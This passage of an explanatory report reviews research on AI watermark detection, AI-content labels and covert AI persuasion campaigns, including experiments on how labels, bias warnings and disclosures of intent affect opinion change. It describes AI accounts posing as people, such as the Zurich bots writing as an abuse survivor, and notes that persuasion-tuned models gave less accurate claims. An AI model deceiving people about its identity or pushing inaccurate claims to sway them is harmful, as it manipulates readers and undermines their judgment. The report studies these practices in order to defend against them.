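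Detection was much weaker than people might expect from the companies' announcements. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens, the length above which the Code requires a watermark. At 400 tokens it recognised 56% to 59%. For code, its AUROC was at most 0.57, close to guessing. OpenAI reported much higher rates for textGrain on psychology passages of the same lengths, but the models and texts were different, so the results don't show which method is better. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the watermark scores, whereas Google's public software includes a trained detector that may do better.

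These results can't show how well commercial watermarks work, because the companies don't disclose their settings. One important setting is a cutoff that turns off marking wherever the next word is too predictable. If a company sets the cutoff so that many words are skipped, much of its factual text may carry hardly any watermark, even though the company can say that it marks its output.

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

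1. Providers release matched samples with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score instead of only a verdict.
2. They disclose the settings they use, including any cutoff and how much text falls below it.
3. Accredited auditors inspect how companies manage their keys, and people can dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.
4. Everyone tests watermarks under a common protocol, with separate results for different languages and kinds of text.
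5. Providers offer a common way to submit a text and receive a score with stated error rates.

A single company could carry out the first two remedies on its own. Disclosing the settings wouldn't reveal the key, and the most effective ways of removing a watermark don't require knowing the settings or the key. The shared way to submit texts would probably help most against covert persuasion, because investigators seldom know which model an operator used. The other remedies would help them judge how much weight to give the result.

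Article 50 allows the European Commission to make some of this compulsory through common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but so far it has judged the Code adequate.

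## Does knowing that a text is machine-written protect readers?

If a platform finds a watermark in a post, or its detector flags the post, it could leave the post up and tell readers that a machine wrote it. This protects readers only if knowing that a machine wrote a text makes them less swayed by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The team told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about who wrote it.

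Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label. Allowing for the margin of error, it could have reduced the increase by at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total. Disbelief can't explain this result, because nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so most of them hadn't already guessed the truth.

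The one exception was that older participants were about 3 points less persuaded by a message with the AI label than by one with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues had picked little-discussed policies on which opinions would move easily, and had GPT-4o argue from evidence and expert endorsements. They expect that a label would reduce persuasion more for AI messages that sound personal.

### Trust, belief and sharing

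Labels make people think less of a text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) had 4,976 Americans and Britons rate headlines with and without a label. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI images instead of text.

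| Experiment | Belief or perceived accuracy | Willingness to share | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wang and colleagues, news article | Down by 4% of the scale | Not measured | No significant change |
| Altay and Gilardi, AI-written headlines | Down by 2–4% of the scale | Slightly down, not significant on its own | Not measured |
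| Wittenberg and colleagues, images (first experiment) | Down by 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change | Not measured |

Readers can therefore doubt a text a little more and still end up with the same opinion of the policy. The basic income article provides weaker evidence of this, because the team didn't ask people beforehand what they thought of the policy, and the article may have persuaded few of them in the first place.

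Readers who learn that a text is machine-written can lose trust in its author without becoming less willing to follow it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. In another experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. Such ratings can be a poor measure of persuasion, because people who call an argument weak may still have moved towards its conclusion.

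### Why the arguments keep working

Labels also fail to reduce persuasion in conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner during it labelled the content as AI-generated. At least 98% of people in each group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. That doesn't explain why labels failed on the written policy messages, since most readers hadn't guessed that those were AI-generated.

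AI seems to persuade mainly through the facts and arguments it offers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the arguments to the person added only 0.4 points in total. Conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message, but the message still moved opinions by about 7 points, so covert posts may persuade readers who never reply.

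*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this explanation by limiting an AI to the message length and typing speed of human debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, making it no more persuasive than the best-prepared debaters. People rated the slower AI as more human-like, so seeming more human did not make up for offering fewer claims.

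A reader who learns that a bot supplied a statistic about rents will still remember the statistic. It may well be false, because the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also made them less accurate. Readers are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Warning readers that a claim is false has more effect than telling them AI wrote it. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling false headlines "false" lowered ratings by 9.3% of the scale, compared with 2.7% for the AI label.

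This explanation has limits. The effect of a conversation fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months among the people researchers could survey again. Facts also seem to change opinions more than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. The label experiments measured opinions and stated intentions, so an AI label might still discourage someone from signing or donating.

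### Bots that pose as people

Some messages persuade because of who appears to be speaking. When one of the Zurich accounts wrote as a survivor of statutory rape, the supposed experience was the evidence, and a reader who learned that no such person existed would have good reason to discard that evidence.

Two experiments that varied whether people thought they were talking to a human reached different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that they held. Introducing the model as an "expert" instead of an AI made no significant difference. But an "expert" isn't necessarily human, and in their comments afterwards, only 45% of the people given that description clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

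In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot presented either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief in the theory fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human one. Knowing that they were talking to an AI thus reduced the chatbot's influence on participants by about 43%, apparently because people saw the supposed human as more neutral.

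That is the best evidence here that exposing a bot could protect people, but the comparison is no longer fully random, because the team left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, all from the group with the human label. Those people had held the theory about as firmly as those who stayed, which makes a large distortion less likely. Health may also be a special case, since people may care more about who is advising them. In both experiments the chatbot argued from evidence against false beliefs, and neither team tested an invented life story or told people the truth after they had been persuaded.

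People can sometimes spot a false identity without a label marking the text as machine-written. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), residents of a place were more likely to accept a real local as local than a language model posing as one, while people from elsewhere showed no such difference. A fake local may therefore fool outsiders more easily than residents, at least with the models of that time.

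### False majorities

An influence operation can also use many accounts to make an opinion look popular. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025) promoted opinions to participants who didn't know where the promotion came from. When it promoted the second most popular opinion, that opinion overtook the most popular one in 70% of cases.

AI labels might weaken this effect but probably wouldn't remove it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied people and AI agents who had to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, but more willing to adopt wording close to the rest of the group's. In groups with many agents, the second tendency was stronger, and people adopted the agents' wording most readily even though they were least satisfied with the result. *More Isn't Always Better*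 (2026) found that people relied more on a panel of AI advisers when the advisers agreed with one another, even though they knew the advisers were all AIs. They seem to have treated the agreement as expert consensus.

Ten accounts run by one operator are no more evidence of public opinion than a single account. Readers can't tell from an AI label on each post that the accounts share an operator, since ten real people might each have used a chatbot to write down their own view. A notice that one operator controls all ten accounts would correct the false impression that ten people hold the same view.

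### What labels do to other text

Platforms will miss some machine text, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the post. Researchers have found a similar effect with warnings on disputed news, which made unlabelled stories seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persists even after the labelling policy is explained to people. Altay and Gilardi tested whether AI labels have this effect and found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments.

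If labels did make readers trust unlabelled posts more, covert persuaders would benefit. In an invented example, a forum has 1,000 posts, of which 300 are machine-written and 10 of those are covert persuasion. A detector labels 60% of the other machine-written posts but only 20% of the covert ones, because their operators disguise them, and it labels no human posts. That leaves 824 unlabelled posts, 8 of them covert. The chance that an unlabelled post is covert is then 0.97%, compared with 1% before labelling, so readers would be wrong to trust it more.

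In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, the AI label reduced the credibility of true and false headlines by about the same amount, and it also made headlines written by humans less credible. A wrongly flagged writer would therefore lose some credibility even if the platform removed nothing. Suspicion alone can do similar harm. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photo or an AI image. People who believed the picture was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photo was real. But people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect the picture.

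Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* tested a label close to what a platform with a detector might use, a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Among 433 people in China, the label lowered the credibility of correct health posts by 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised that of false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that this is because readers associate machines with objectivity and because attitudes to AI are more favourable in China. They had also chosen false posts that people found unconvincing, which left plenty of room for ratings to rise. No other experiment described here found that a label made false text more believable, so the result needs repeating.

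Labels may also lose their effect as they become common. In an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, described in the face-evaluation paper, people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI texts. On a site such as LinkedIn, where machine text is already common, a label would be unremarkable. Familiarity with AI may also weaken labels. When Wang and colleagues first gave people a short explanation of generative AI, the label caused a smaller drop in the article's perceived accuracy. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, the label caused no significant drop once people read that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. None of these experiments followed people through months of seeing labels every day.

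### Naming the campaign instead of the machine

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a fuller warning, showing a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim. Opinion in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half the shift in the other groups, and the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 policies. People argued back more and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable. All three groups already knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chatbot, so the reduction came from learning how and why it was trying to persuade them.

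Warning readers about a chatbot's bias can also help protect them from persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A warning that it was biased against the participant's own party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and people argued back more instead of disengaging. Because ChatGPT's corrections were accurate, the warning helped protect false beliefs in this case.

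Telling people that a chatbot comes from a foreign country may not protect them from being persuaded by it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that a chatbot came from either a Chinese or an American company. Before the conversation, people trusted the intentions of the chatbot presented as Chinese less, but it changed their minds just as much. However, the introduction described an ordinary commercial product. A notice that a foreign government was secretly paying for a campaign might alarm people more.

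These results create a trade-off, because a detector can apply AI labels automatically, whereas someone has to discover an operator's aim. If a text would normally shift opinions by *E* points, labels reach a share *s* of readers in time and each label removes a share *r* of the effect, then

average remaining effect = *E* × (1 − *s* × *r*).

Suppose *E* is 10 points. A fuller notice that halves the effect but reaches only 5% of readers leaves an average effect of 9.75 points. An AI label that reaches 80% of readers leaves all 10 points if it has no effect, as the main estimate for policy messages suggests. If the label removed 18% of the effect, the most that experiment's margin of error allows, it would leave about 8.6 points. The fuller notice would have to reach 29% of readers to do as well.

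Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit, because an organisation could otherwise lie about its chatbot's purpose. A covert operator won't disclose anything, so investigators would have to establish the purpose themselves.
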